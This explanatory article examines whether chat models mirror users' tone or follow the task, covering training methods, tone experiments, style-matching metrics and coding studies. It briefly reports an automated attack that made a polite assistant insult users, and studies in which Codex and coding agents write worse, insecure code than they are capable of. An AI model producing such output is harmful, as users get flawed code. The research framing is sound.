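# Whether chat models copy the user's style or follow the task

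## What the question means and how a chat model is made

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that replies to written messages. Some users say please and thank you, some swear, some type half a sentence without capitals, and some give three paragraphs of background before their question. A chat model begins as a program that continues text, and text usually keeps the style it started in, so a rude message might well draw a rude reply. But developers then train it further to do what users ask, and a user who insults the model while asking it to add some numbers still wants the correct answer. Researchers can measure how much a message's style still affects the reply after that training, and their results differ depending on which part of the reply they look at.

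A *surface feature* is a property of a message that can change while the task stays the same, such as politeness, length or formality. The *task content* is what the message asks for, including the facts and constraints needed to answer it. "What is 17 × 24?" and "what's 17 x 24, you useless machine" have different surface features but the same task content.

### From predicting text to answering questions

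A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of a text that breaks off after "The study found that", where a model might give "participants" a probability of 8% and "women" 6%, with the rest split among thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. During training, the model makes these predictions over trillions of tokens, largely from the web. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable. The result is a *pretrained model*, also called a base model.

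Pretraining does not mark questions as things to answer. *The many masks LLMs wear*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, explains that a pretrained model given a question about the capital of France may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany, Italy and the UK, because runs of similar questions are common in its training text. If the text is laid out as a script, with the question after the label "User" and the label "Assistant" at the end, the most likely continuation is an answer, although the model will then write the user's next question too.

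Here, *instruction tuning* means all the further training that turns a pretrained model into a chat model. Developers often call the whole process post-training and use "instruction tuning" only for its first step, in which they collect instructions, pair each with a good response, and train the model on the pairs. Barolo points out that the model still learns to predict the next token, as it did in pretraining, but the text is now a helpful reply to an instruction.

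The second step is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare several replies to the same message. A separate model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which reply people would prefer. Training then makes the chat model more likely to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the model that the first step produced.

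The recipe became standard after *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI had built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The paper starts from the difference between predicting the next token of a web page and following a user's instructions. OpenAI hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for the example replies and about 33,000 for the comparisons, a tiny amount of data compared with the pretraining text. The contractors still preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

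Current practice varies more than this outline suggests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in commercial systems as a continuing process in which companies keep revising the preference data and reward models. Some developers drop the separate reward model. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), the LFM2 models learned the chat format from example replies and then trained directly on preference data. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) also describes a newer kind of training in which a program judges the reply, for instance by running a unit test on code or checking for an exact match with the known answer. Such a check rewards correct answers regardless of tone, so it can't shape tone the way RLHF can with human raters, who see both.

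### Two predictions

If a chat model still behaved like a pretrained one, it should answer a rude, careless message in the same style. Its answer should also be shorter, sloppier and more often wrong, because careless questions on the web presumably tend to sit near careless answers, and a faithful continuation would reproduce those flaws. If instruction tuning had fully taught the model to follow the task instead, it should give the same answer however the user asks the question.

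A chat model produces its replies by predicting tokens, just as a pretrained model does. Instruction tuning changes which continuations are probable. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many different characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, similarly says that OpenAI fine-tunes its models on conversations and designs them to play only one participant. If that is right, a chat model is still continuing a text, but the text is a dialogue in which one speaker is helpful and hard to provoke. Such characters are common in writing, so a calm reply to an insult is weak evidence that a model has stopped continuing text, though it is good evidence that the model is not copying the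 last speaker.

The model's behaviour also depends partly on what the contractors wrote and preferred. If they answered rude messages calmly, training on their replies makes a calm reply the likely continuation of a rude message. If they never saw a rude message, the model has to generalise from polite ones, and its response can't be predicted from the training method alone.

### One question in four wordings

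A user could ask the multiplication question from above, whose answer is 408, neutrally ("What is 17 × 24?"), politely ("Hello! Could you please tell me what 17 × 24 is? Thank you so much"), rudely ("what's 17 x 24, you useless machine"), or at length (two hundred words about a kitchen floor that needs 17 rows of 24 tiles).

The style of a reply could respond to the user's style in three ways. *Style matching* means the reply moves towards the user's style; papers also call this mirroring, convergence or accommodation. *Compensation* means the reply moves away from the user's tone, as when an angry message gets an especially gentle answer. Indifference means the model keeps to its *default style*, the one it uses however the user writes. The invented replies below show the difference.

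| Wording | Matching | Compensation | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 17 × 24 = 408. | 17 × 24 = 408. | 17 × 24 = 408. |
| Polite | Of course! It's 408. Thank you for asking, and have a lovely day! | 408. | 17 × 24 = 408. |
| Rude | 408. Buy a calculator. | It's 408. I'm sorry this has been frustrating, and I'm happy to go through the steps. | 17 × 24 = 408. |
| Very long | Three paragraphs about the kitchen, with 408 in the last. | 408. | 17 × 24 = 408. |

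The neutral row is needed to tell compensation from indifference. Suppose a model answers the rude message with "Certainly! The answer is 408." If it gives the same reply to the neutral message, the rudeness had no effect, and the polite tone is only the model's default style. One reply can't show whether a model is matching, compensating or indifferent, so a researcher has to vary the rudeness of the message and compare the replies. If the replies get ruder as the messages do, the model is matching; if they get less rude, it is compensating; if they don't change, it is indifferent.

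A model may also match some features of a user's style and not others. It could return a user's pleasantries but ignore the length of the message, or write casually to a casual user but stay civil to an abusive one. Some matching is normal between people, so it is not surprising by itself in a model. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, therefore compared what sixteen models wrote in existing dialogues with what the human speakers had written at the same point.

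### Four outcomes

All the replies in the table contain the right number, so they differ only in style and length. Those are two of the four outcomes that a change of wording could affect. The other two are correctness and substance. Correctness is whether the answer matches a known right answer, in this case 408. Substance is what the reply tells the user, recommends, leaves out or refuses when there is no known right answer. A bare multiplication leaves almost no room for differences in substance, but the tiling message leaves some. One reply might give only 408, while another might also advise buying about 450 to allow for breakages. Both are correct, but the user who isn't told to buy extra may run out of tiles.

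The four don't all respond to tone in the same way, so they can't be treated as a single "sensitivity to tone", and a finding about one may not hold for the rest. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 88.70% accuracy on 570 questions under polite wording and 89.04% under rude wording over ten runs. The gap is about two questions, and the range of scores for polite wording lies entirely inside the range for rude wording. Token counts differed much more, averaging about 1,366 under polite wording and 1,199 under rude wording, a 12% drop.

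Even on correctness alone, the findings conflict. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions, each written in five tones. Accuracy rose from 80.8% on the very polite versions to 84.8% on the very rude ones, a difference of two questions out of 50. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found the opposite tendency across GPT, Gemini and Llama models. Of 36 comparisons involving very rude prompts, 27 favoured the neutral or very polite wording, though not all of the differences were statistically significant and Gemini was comparatively stable. Neither result shows whether the models became curt or apologetic, because a multiple-choice score records only whether the chosen option was right. Nor does copying a user's style imply wrong answers, since a model could echo the user's slang perfectly and get every sum right.

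Developers also want different things from the four. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes between defaults that a user can shift implicitly, such as tone and style, and defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, such as truthfulness and objectivity, which "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". By this standard, a model should be able to turn casual for a casual user without changing its facts to suit the user's mood. OpenAI presents this as an aim and adds that its production models do not yet fully behave this way.

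### When the manner is part of the request

The line between surface features and task content is often blurred. For example, "Don't waste my time" is rude, but it also asks for a short answer. If a model replies in four words, it may be matching the user's terse style or following the request, and we can't tell which from the reply alone.

A researcher can separate the effects of tone and instructions by varying them independently. "A short answer would be lovely, thank you" politely asks for brevity, while "You useless machine" is rude but asks for nothing. If replies shrink after requests for brevity but not after the bare insult, obedience explains the result. If the bare insult shortens them too, rudeness has some effect of its own. Many experiments use a *tone prefix*, a polite, neutral or rude sentence placed before an otherwise unchanged question. A hidden request in the prefix limits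 what such an experiment can show.

Even a bare insult suggests that the user is irritated, however, and a sensible human assistant might skip the pleasantries for that reason. OpenAI's policy allows for this kind of inference. Its Model Spec sets a professional tone as the default and lets users change it either by instruction or implicitly, through their own tone. In its examples, the model should answer "Hello." with an offer of assistance, and "Yo! What's up?" would be a violation. If the user writes "yooooooooo", "Yo! What's up?" is the right reply and the offer of assistance is too formal. (OpenAI updated the document in August 2026; the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) does not mention tone.) Anthropic has a similar policy in its constitution for Claude, which describes the character it wants its models to have. Claude can be more playful in casual conversation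 and more precise in technical discussion while its core identity stays the same.

This weakens the second prediction as stated earlier. A model that follows its task perfectly, in OpenAI's sense, will still vary its replies with the wording, because it will treat some surface features as instructions about style. Copying the user and following the task both produce "Yo!" in reply to "yooooooooo", so a test built on such messages can't distinguish the two. A sum with an insult attached is a more useful test. A model that copies the user would return the insult, while a model that follows the task should not, because hardly anyone who calls a chat model useless is asking to be insulted.

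Length raises the same difficulty less obviously, because extra words usually add facts. If the two hundred words about the kitchen floor mention a doorway that takes up six tiles, the right answer changes from 408 to 402, and a model that gave the same answer to the short and long versions would be making a mistake. A test that pads a question to measure the effect of length must therefore use padding that doesn't change the right answer.

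## Why pretrained models continue in the style of the prompt, and what size does

A web page that opens with several spelling mistakes probably has more further down, because the same person wrote the rest. A model trained to predict web pages will do better if it learns this pattern. A pretrained model continues in the style of its prompt without being instructed to, because the style is evidence about what comes next.

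*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes this argument formally. People's beliefs and aims shape what they write, but the training text contains only their words. Most documents are fairly coherent, though, so what the opening reveals about the author limits how the text can continue. One example in the paper begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". To continue it well, a model has to predict what else a person with that belief would write, even though the belief is false and rare in the training text.

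Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia with three kinds of author. Some believe one set of propositions, some believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each of the 10,000 articles came from a single author, without a label for the kind. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the articles, then trained a simple classifier that identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through each article. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first kind of author, 89% of its output fitted that kind. So the network had learned to track the kind of author without labels, and this affected its output.

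Andreas also describes a network trained on real text that tracked tone. In 2017, researchers trained it on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One unit came to track whether a review was favourable, well enough to predict ratings with 92% accuracy. The network wrote praise when the researchers held that unit at its highest value and complaints when they held it at its lowest.

### A formula for the inferred source

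If z stands for a possible source of the text, the probability of a reply is:

p(reply | prompt) = Σ_z p(z | prompt) × p(reply | z, prompt)

The first factor is how likely each source is, given the prompt. The second is how likely that source is to write the reply. Multiplying the two for each source and adding up the results gives the prediction.

Suppose 20% of sources are careless and 80% are careful. Careless sources write sloppily 60% of the time and careful ones 15%. Careless sources get 30% of their answers wrong and careful ones 5%. Before the model sees any prompt, the expected error rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

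Sloppy prompts from careless sources make up 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of all prompts, and sloppy prompts from careful sources make up 0.8 × 0.15 = 12%. A sloppy prompt therefore raises the chance that the source is careless from 20% to 50%, and raises the expected error rate to 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%. A tidy prompt lowers the expected error rate to about 7.6%. The task and the model's knowledge are the same in both cases.

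A prompt may also contain several separate pieces of text by the same source. If the pieces are otherwise independent, each sloppy one multiplies the odds of a careless source by four (60% divided by 15%):

| Sloppy pieces in the prompt | Chance that the source is careless | Expected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 80% | 25% |
| 3 | 94% | 28.5% |

The source can be a site or a type of document as well as a person. In a forum thread, one person asks and another answers, so a sloppy question is evidence about the answer only if careless askers and careless answerers tend to use the same sites. The style of a question is therefore a weaker clue to its answer than the first half of an essay is to the second.

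The formula is a rule of probability that holds for any predictor and any way of dividing text into sources, so it doesn't show that a model carries out the sum internally. It takes evidence to show that a model's predictions shift with the prompt the way a good guess about the source would shift them.

### Why a better predictor should react more strongly

A weak model may pick up sloppiness only some of the time. Suppose the signal it detects is twice, rather than four times, as common among careless sources as among careful ones. A sloppy prompt then raises the chance of a careless source to only 33%, and the expected error rate to 13.3%. For a model that can't detect sloppiness, the expected error rate stays at 10%.

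Pretraining pushes the model towards predicting a 17.5% error rate after sloppy prompts. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. After sloppy prompts, it averages 0.490 for a model that always predicts 10% errors and 0.464 for one that predicts 17.5%. The difference is small, but it recurs throughout the training text, and a larger model has more capacity to learn small regularities of this kind.

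How much a sloppy prompt lowers a model's accuracy depends on the model's skill as well as its ability to detect sloppiness. A tiny model that gets 40% of sums wrong whatever the prompt does no better after a tidy prompt than after a sloppy one. A large model that could get every sum right would still get 17.5% wrong after a sloppy prompt if it predicted its sources faithfully. So as models grow, their answers can improve after every kind of prompt while the gap between tidy and sloppy prompts widens.

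This applies only to features of the prompt that help predict the text that follows. If rude questions on the web got answers as accurate as those to polite ones, a better predictor would learn to ignore rudeness when solving an arithmetic problem, though it might still predict a rude tone in the reply.

### Rude prompts and the Gopher models

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes six pretrained models from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that are well suited to testing the effect of size. They range from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, and all were trained on 300 billion tokens from the same collection of web pages, books, news and code. The largest is called Gopher. The researchers took about 10,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 openings from English web text, and had the models write 25 continuations of each. An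 automatic classifier called Perspective API scored the openings and continuations for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect that is likely to make people leave a discussion.

More toxic prompts led to more toxic continuations, and larger models followed the prompts more closely. This effect of size levelled off near 7.1 billion parameters, the second-largest size. When the models wrote without a prompt, toxicity was low and did not rise with size, so the larger models were not more toxic in general.

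In the same paper, Rae and colleagues gave the models a few labelled comments and asked them to classify new ones as toxic or not. The smaller models did no better than chance, while the largest scored about 0.76 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. This fits the idea that larger models match tone more closely because they recognise it better, although the researchers didn't test whether one ability causes the other. The levelling off is unsurprising, because once a model's reaction is as strong as the correlation in its training text, a stronger reaction would make its predictions worse.

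Rae and colleagues then put a description of an assistant in front of the conversation, including an instruction "to be respectful, polite, and inclusive", and turned the toxic openings into questions from a user. With this prompt, the toxicity of replies tended to fall slightly as model size increased from 117 million parameters, except after the most toxic questions. After highly toxic questions, the larger models' replies were about as toxic as the smallest model's, whereas without the description replies had become more toxic with size.

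The models' parameters were the same in both tests, but the prompt in the second contained a rude user and a polite assistant and left the assistant to speak next. Rae and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that larger models take better account of such a description. If so, larger models respond more strongly to whatever the prompt shows about the next speaker, which can make their tone more or less polite. The comparison is imperfect because the second test used questions where the first used sentence openings. The description was also easy to override deliberately. In parallel work that the paper reports, an automated attack got the same polite assistant to insult the user and recite discriminatory jokes.

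### Buggy prompts and Codex

OpenAI found a similar pattern with errors instead of insults. It had made its Codex models by further training GPT models to predict the next token in public code from GitHub, without instruction tuning. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex on 158 programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark. Each problem describes a function, and automatic tests check whether the model's code works.

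For 30 of the problems, the researchers wrote a solution with one subtle bug. The bugs were ordinary mistakes, such as an off-by-one count or a single mistyped character, and the code usually ran but gave a wrong answer. Codex then attempted each new problem under three conditions, in which it first saw three other problems with correct solutions, three other problems with buggy solutions, or no examples.

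Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. In some runs, the prompt included a comment instructing the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs, but this helped only a little. Codex also fell short of its best when it had no examples, as the formula predicts for a model that starts from a mixture of careful and careless sources.

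*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, points out that larger Codex models wrote more correct code even after buggy prompts, though they improved faster with size after clean ones. The study classes the result as "unwanted imitation", because buggy code in the training text tends to precede more buggy code, while a programmer asking for help wants the best code the model can write.

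Chen and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, that Codex was misaligned with its user. Their test requires that the model be able to produce what the user wants and to tell when the user wants it. The results after correct examples support the first condition. For the second, the researchers assumed that a little more training would teach the model to recognise the instruction about bugs. This is plausible, but they didn't try it.

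Chen and colleagues also considered that the bugs might simply have confused Codex, since strange input often makes models perform worse. They thought this was unlikely to be a large factor because GitHub is full of code with similar bugs, so the prompts were ordinary by the standards of the training text. Three examples in a row also demonstrate the task, and a model may copy the kind of solution they show without making any general guess about how careful the programmer is. This explanation is harder to dismiss, because the Codex test can't distinguish it from the model inferring that the programmer is careless.

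### What newer models do

The strongest current models still copy flaws from the code around them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested five chat models as coding agents, with tools for reading and editing a project's files: Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3. The researchers made 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects. In each task, they removed some code at the site of a known memory flaw and asked the agent to rewrite it from a short description. Similar code elsewhere in the project was safe in one task of each pair and unsafe in the other. They then compiled the result and ran it on an input that triggers the flaw.

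All five agents did worse in the unsafe version, by 25 to 49 percentage points (35.4 on average), even though these models are very good at finding security flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol's code passed 91% of the time in the safe version and 42% in the unsafe one. When asked to review their own faulty code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked instead to explain the code, they attributed the faulty choice to similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. As with Codex, the models often wrote worse code than they could have.

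Memorization can't explain these gaps, because Chen and colleagues and Sun and colleagues each gave a model the same task in different contexts, and anything it remembered about the task was available both times. Memorization does explain some of the bugs that models write. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), Guo, Ye and colleagues gave seven models the code that came before 546 historical bugs in Java projects and asked them to continue it. On average, 44.44% of the bugs the models wrote were identical to the historical ones, and for GPT-4o the figure was 82.61%. The models had probably seen the original buggy code in training. In support of this, *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found that code models reproduced bugs more often than fixes, especially when the training data contained only the buggy version.

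A second experiment by Sun and colleagues helps with the question that Codex left open. They asked three of the agents to write 96 web applications, each in a project that already held other, unrelated applications. Compared with projects that held no other applications, the share of new applications that were both correct and secure fell by 3.4 percentage points on average when the existing ones were insecure, and rose by 4.4 when they were secure. Existing applications made only a small difference when their flaws were of a kind that couldn't occur in the new application. If the agents had been inferring that the programmer was generally careless, any serious flaw should have made their code worse. It seems more likely that they were using particular pieces of code as templates.

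Older models did sometimes generalise from one kind of bad text to another. Andreas describes tests on TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. A model gave about 38% truthful answers with an ordinary prompt, under 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience on other topics, and 58% after a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith. None of these prompts revealed the answers, so a template for a particular answer can't explain the change, but the model's inference about what kind of source it was continuing can. The contrast with the coding agents doesn't establish that models in general have stopped inferring sources, because false claims and security holes are very different material and the agents have had a great deal of instruction tuning.

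A programmer who joins a project should usually follow its conventions, and a developer may want an instruction-tuned agent to do the same. Telling the agents to follow the existing style increased both the benefit of secure neighbouring code and the harm from insecure neighbouring code. For GLM 5.3, that harm doubled from 4.5 to 9 percentage points. A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code returned Opus 5 to the level it reached when working alone, but had no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents may therefore copy flaws partly because they treat existing code as an unstated instruction. The same difficulty arises with casual greetings, but the mistake does more damage in code.

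The evidence on toxicity is older. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, used models from 2022 to 2024 and a set of prompts chosen to draw out toxic text. They report a "toxicity probability" for the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of two small models:

| Model | After toxic prompts | After non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 98.75% | 20.33% |
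| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 62.79% | 2.58% |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 99.50% | 21.67% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 79.26% | 4.67% |

The paper describes this figure as an average toxicity score, which can't be right because it is higher than the maximum scores in the same table. It is presumably the share of prompts that drew a toxic continuation. If so, instruction tuning made both models less toxic, but they remained very sensitive to the prompt. The gap between toxic and non-toxic prompts fell from about 78 percentage points to 75 for Mistral and from 78 to 60 for Llama.

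Unlike DeepMind and OpenAI in 2021, neither Zhang and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues compared models of different sizes within one family. Their newer results show that strong models can still reproduce flaws in the context, but not whether the gap still grows with size.

### The simulator account

In 2022, an essay that became influential in the AI safety community proposed a general way to think about results like these. It describes a pretrained model as a *simulator* and the characters in the text it produces as *simulacra*. A model can continue the speech of a rude or polite character without being rude or polite itself, just as the laws of physics govern how people behave without sharing their goals. The prompt sets up the scene, and the model generates what would plausibly happen next.

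A model can simulate a character of any competence up to the limit of its own ability, so a more capable model can imitate an incompetent programmer more accurately. This explains why the gap grew in the Codex test and why Gopher's tone depended on whether the prompt described a polite assistant. It also explains why a model that predicts text with low error can still give false answers, since a wrong answer is the better prediction when the likely speaker would get it wrong.

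One objection is that this account describes an ideal predictor, and real models fall well short of one. Andreas, who is sympathetic to the idea, says real models don't infer authors as cleanly as the network trained on the toy encyclopedia did. If they did, they wouldn't contradict themselves within a single document. The experiments Andreas collects show models tracking narrow things like the sentiment of a review, but they don't show models forming a full picture of an author's beliefs and aims.

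A second objection is that the account can explain almost anything after the fact. If a model answers a sloppy question badly, a defender can say it was simulating a careless person, and if it answers well, a patient expert. To test the account, a researcher has to say in advance which source the prompt suggests and what else that source would do. The experiment with irrelevant security flaws comes close to such a test, and its results fit poorly with the idea that the model was simulating a generally careless programmer. A defender could reply that real programmers are often careless about one kind of flaw and careful about another. That is true, but it makes the account harder to refute.

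The most serious problem with applying the simulator account to chat models is that it was a theory of training by prediction. During pretraining a model never acts on its own output, so it isn't rewarded for bringing about any particular result. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for its own replies, and can favour a reply that no writer in the training text would have produced. Marks and colleagues keep part of the simulator account in their persona idea, which treats this later training as selecting and refining one character. But when a program rewards code for passing its tests, the training favours any code that passes, even if no recognisable character would write it.

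## Do replies match the user's style in real conversations?

The experiments with toxic and buggy prompts used text that researchers had chosen. Researchers have also studied logs of real conversations to see what happens with the messages people actually send. Most of the work described here uses a log called WildChat. *WildChat* (2024) reports collecting about a million conversations by giving people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to record their chats.

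Two studies of WildChat seem to contradict each other, in large part because they measured different things. Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau (2025), in *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models*, found that chat models match their users less than people match each other. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, found that ChatGPT matches its users more than people do in comparable conversations.

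Both rely mainly on *function words*, grammatical words such as articles, pronouns and prepositions. People need these words whatever the subject and rarely notice how often they use them, so researchers can count them to compare style without comparing topics. The usual tool is LIWC, a program with a list of words for each class. But much of what most people would call style, such as insults, missing capital letters and emoji, hardly affects these counts.

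### Two ways to measure matching

*Language Style Matching*, or LSM, compares how often two speakers use each class of function word. If articles make up a share a of one speaker's words and a share b of the other's, the score for articles is:

LSM = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Rates of 10% and 6% give 1 − 4/16 = 0.75, or 75%. Identical rates give 100%, and the score is zero if only one speaker uses any articles. The overall score is the average over all the classes. (The formula in LIWC's *Understanding and Using LSM* also adds 0.0001 to the denominator, to avoid dividing by zero when neither speaker uses a class.) Swapping the speakers doesn't change the result, so LSM can't show who adapted to whom. It also can't show whether anyone adapted, because two strangers who happen to write alike would score highly.

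The *coordination score* measures whether a feature in one message makes the same feature more likely in the reply. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011), in *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, define it as:

coordination = P(reply has the feature | message has it) − P(reply has the feature)

The feature is usually whether a message contains at least one word from a class. If 60% of replies to messages with a negation contain a negation, compared with 40% of all replies, the score is 0.20. A score of zero means the message made no difference, and a negative score means the replies moved away from the other speaker's usage. Each speaker gets a separate score.

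Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee calculated this score for 220,579 exchanges from film scripts. The characters coordinated on all nine classes of function words, though less than people on Twitter did. Film characters gain nothing socially by matching each other, so the scriptwriters probably picked up the habit from real conversation. A model trained on written dialogue could learn it too.

### Durandard and colleagues: too little matching

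Durandard and colleagues calculated LSM for WildChat and for LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with 25 models. They kept English conversations with at least two exchanges and at least 20 words in every message, which left 29,037 from WildChat and 23,411 from LMSYS. In LMSYS, the models' average LSM ranged from 62.9% for LLaMA-13B to 71.6% for Claude 2, although the Claude 2 figure comes from only 59 conversations. In WildChat, GPT-3.5 averaged 68.5% and GPT-4 averaged 68.2%.

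LIWC's developers give 83% to 94% as the normal range for style matching in human conversations, and 75% to 88% for pairs of ordinary texts that are not conversations. By that standard, a user and a chat model match each other's style less than ordinary texts that are not part of a conversation.

We can't conclude much from this gap because the human range comes from a LIWC tutorial, not from conversations like those in WildChat.

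Durandard and colleagues warn that scores depend heavily on the setting. Short messages also lower the scores. Suppose that a user and a model both use negations for 1% of their words. If the user writes only 40 words in the conversation, there is a two in three chance that none of them is a negation. The model's several hundred words will probably include a few. The score for negations then drops to nearly zero, even though the user and the model have identical habits. With eight classes, that alone lowers the average by about 12 points.

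To compare models on the same material, Durandard and colleagues also asked chat models with 3 to 72 billion parameters to finish stories from 571 novel excerpts. Average scores ranged from 77.2% to 81.6%, and the larger models in a family tended to score slightly lower. These scores are higher than those for the chats, but the excerpt and the continuation are both fiction, so they would probably use function words in similar proportions anyway.

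The researchers then tried to raise the scores of one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, on 300 prompts taken equally from WildChat, the novels and a set of artificial chats. Explaining LSM to the model and telling it to score as highly as possible raised its average from 64.4% to 67.2%. Giving it a warm, accommodating persona raised the average to 66.7%. The most effective method, which raised the average to 71.1%, adjusted the model's word probabilities directly. For example, if the reply so far had a lower share of articles than the prompt, the software made articles more likely.

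With the adjusted probabilities, the score reached 85.3% on the novels but rose only from 56.4% to 61.1% on the WildChat prompts. The method is crude, and a better one might do more. But it deliberately pushes the model towards the user's word rates and still fell far short of 83% on WildChat, so 83% may be an unrealistic standard for a reply to a typical chatbot request.

### Blevins: too much matching

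Blevins applied the coordination score to WildChat conversations with two to ten exchanges, in eight languages, with up to 5,000 conversations per language. For comparison, Blevins scored two collections of English conversations between people. DailyDialog contains everyday dialogues, and in the Ubuntu corpus volunteers help people with computer problems.

Blevins also measured coordination on the 100 most frequent nouns in each collection. The table's column that excludes negations is a simple average of Blevins's scores for the other eight classes of function words.

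| Speaker | All function words | Negations | Without negations | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in WildChat | .068 | .213 | .050 | .442 |
| Users in WildChat | .035 | .081 | .029 | .141 |
| People in DailyDialog | .036 | −.005 | .041 | .132 |
| People asking for help in Ubuntu | .022 | .012 | .023 | .104 |
| People giving help in Ubuntu | .020 | .011 | .021 | .103 |

ChatGPT's coordination score for function words is about twice that of its users and of the people in DailyDialog. Negations account for much of the gap. Without them, ChatGPT scores only slightly higher than the people in DailyDialog (.050 to .041), who coordinated more than ChatGPT on articles, conjunctions, prepositions and quantifiers (words such as "few" and "much"). ChatGPT scored higher than the Ubuntu speakers on every class. So the evidence that ChatGPT over-matches function words depends on which human conversations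 we compare it with.

Negations may score so highly because they are often part of the task. A reply to "my code doesn't run" is likely to contain "not" or "doesn't" whatever style the model uses, because it has to discuss something that doesn't work.

ChatGPT had a higher average score than its users in all eight languages, from .048 in Portuguese to .135 in Italian. The Italian figure is hard to compare with the rest because the Italian dictionary covers only five of the classes, and one of them, quantifiers, scored .337. Since the difference appears in every language, it is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of English. But without human conversations in the other seven languages for comparison, the scores can't show that ChatGPT over-matches in them.

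### How both findings can be true

LSM measures how similar two speakers' styles are overall, while coordination measures whether a reply changes when the message does. A speaker can score high on one and low on the other. In the invented example below, 4% of a user's words are negations. A friend uses negations about as often, but no more after messages that contain them than after messages that don't. A chat model rarely uses negations, but uses them more often after the user does.

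| | Negations as a share of words | LSM with the user | Replies with a negation, after a message with one | Replies with a negation, overall | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 3% | 86% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Chat model | 1% | 40% | 50% | 40% | .10 |

The model matches the user's style much less than the friend does when measured by language style matching (LSM), but more when measured by coordination. A model can therefore have a strong default style that is far from the user's own and still adjust around that default in response to the user's wording.

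The real results differ by word class as this explanation suggests. Durandard and colleagues found that LSM was highest for prepositions and lowest for negations, while Blevins found that ChatGPT's coordination in English was lowest for prepositions and highest for negations. Almost everyone uses prepositions at a similar rate, which makes LSM high. Almost every long reply also contains a preposition whatever the user wrote, so coordination can't rise much.

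Researchers who study human conversation met the same problem earlier. Friends may write alike because they are alike, so similarity alone is not evidence that one is adjusting to the other. In *Mark My Words! Linguistic Style Accommodation in Social Media*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Gamon and Dumais (2011) separated general similarity between two people in a Twitter conversation from one person's adjustment to the other.

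There is also more direct evidence that chat models have a default style that is hard to shift. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), researchers instructed GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models to be sarcastic or cold. As the conversations went on, the sarcastic replies became less hostile and the cold ones warmer, moving back towards each model's usual style. The models were following an instruction rather than a user's example, but if their default style can return despite an explicit instruction, it could presumably also return when a user writes in a different style.

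### The effect of long replies

ChatGPT writes much more than most of its users, and this affects the coordination score. Suppose that 30% of user messages and 60% of replies contain a negation, and that in 24% of exchanges both do. The model's score is 24/30 − .60 = .20, while the user's score, calculated from the same exchanges, is 24/60 − .30 = .10. The association is the same in both directions, but the model appears to coordinate twice as much because negations are twice as common in its replies.

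The actual calculation for users pairs each reply with the user's next message, so the two directions don't use exactly the same data. But the distortion remains, and it seems to matter in Blevins's figures. ChatGPT's score was 164% higher than its users' on negations, which short messages often lack, but only 22% higher on prepositions, which most messages contain. Some of the apparent asymmetry between ChatGPT and its users may therefore reflect only the difference in the length of their messages.

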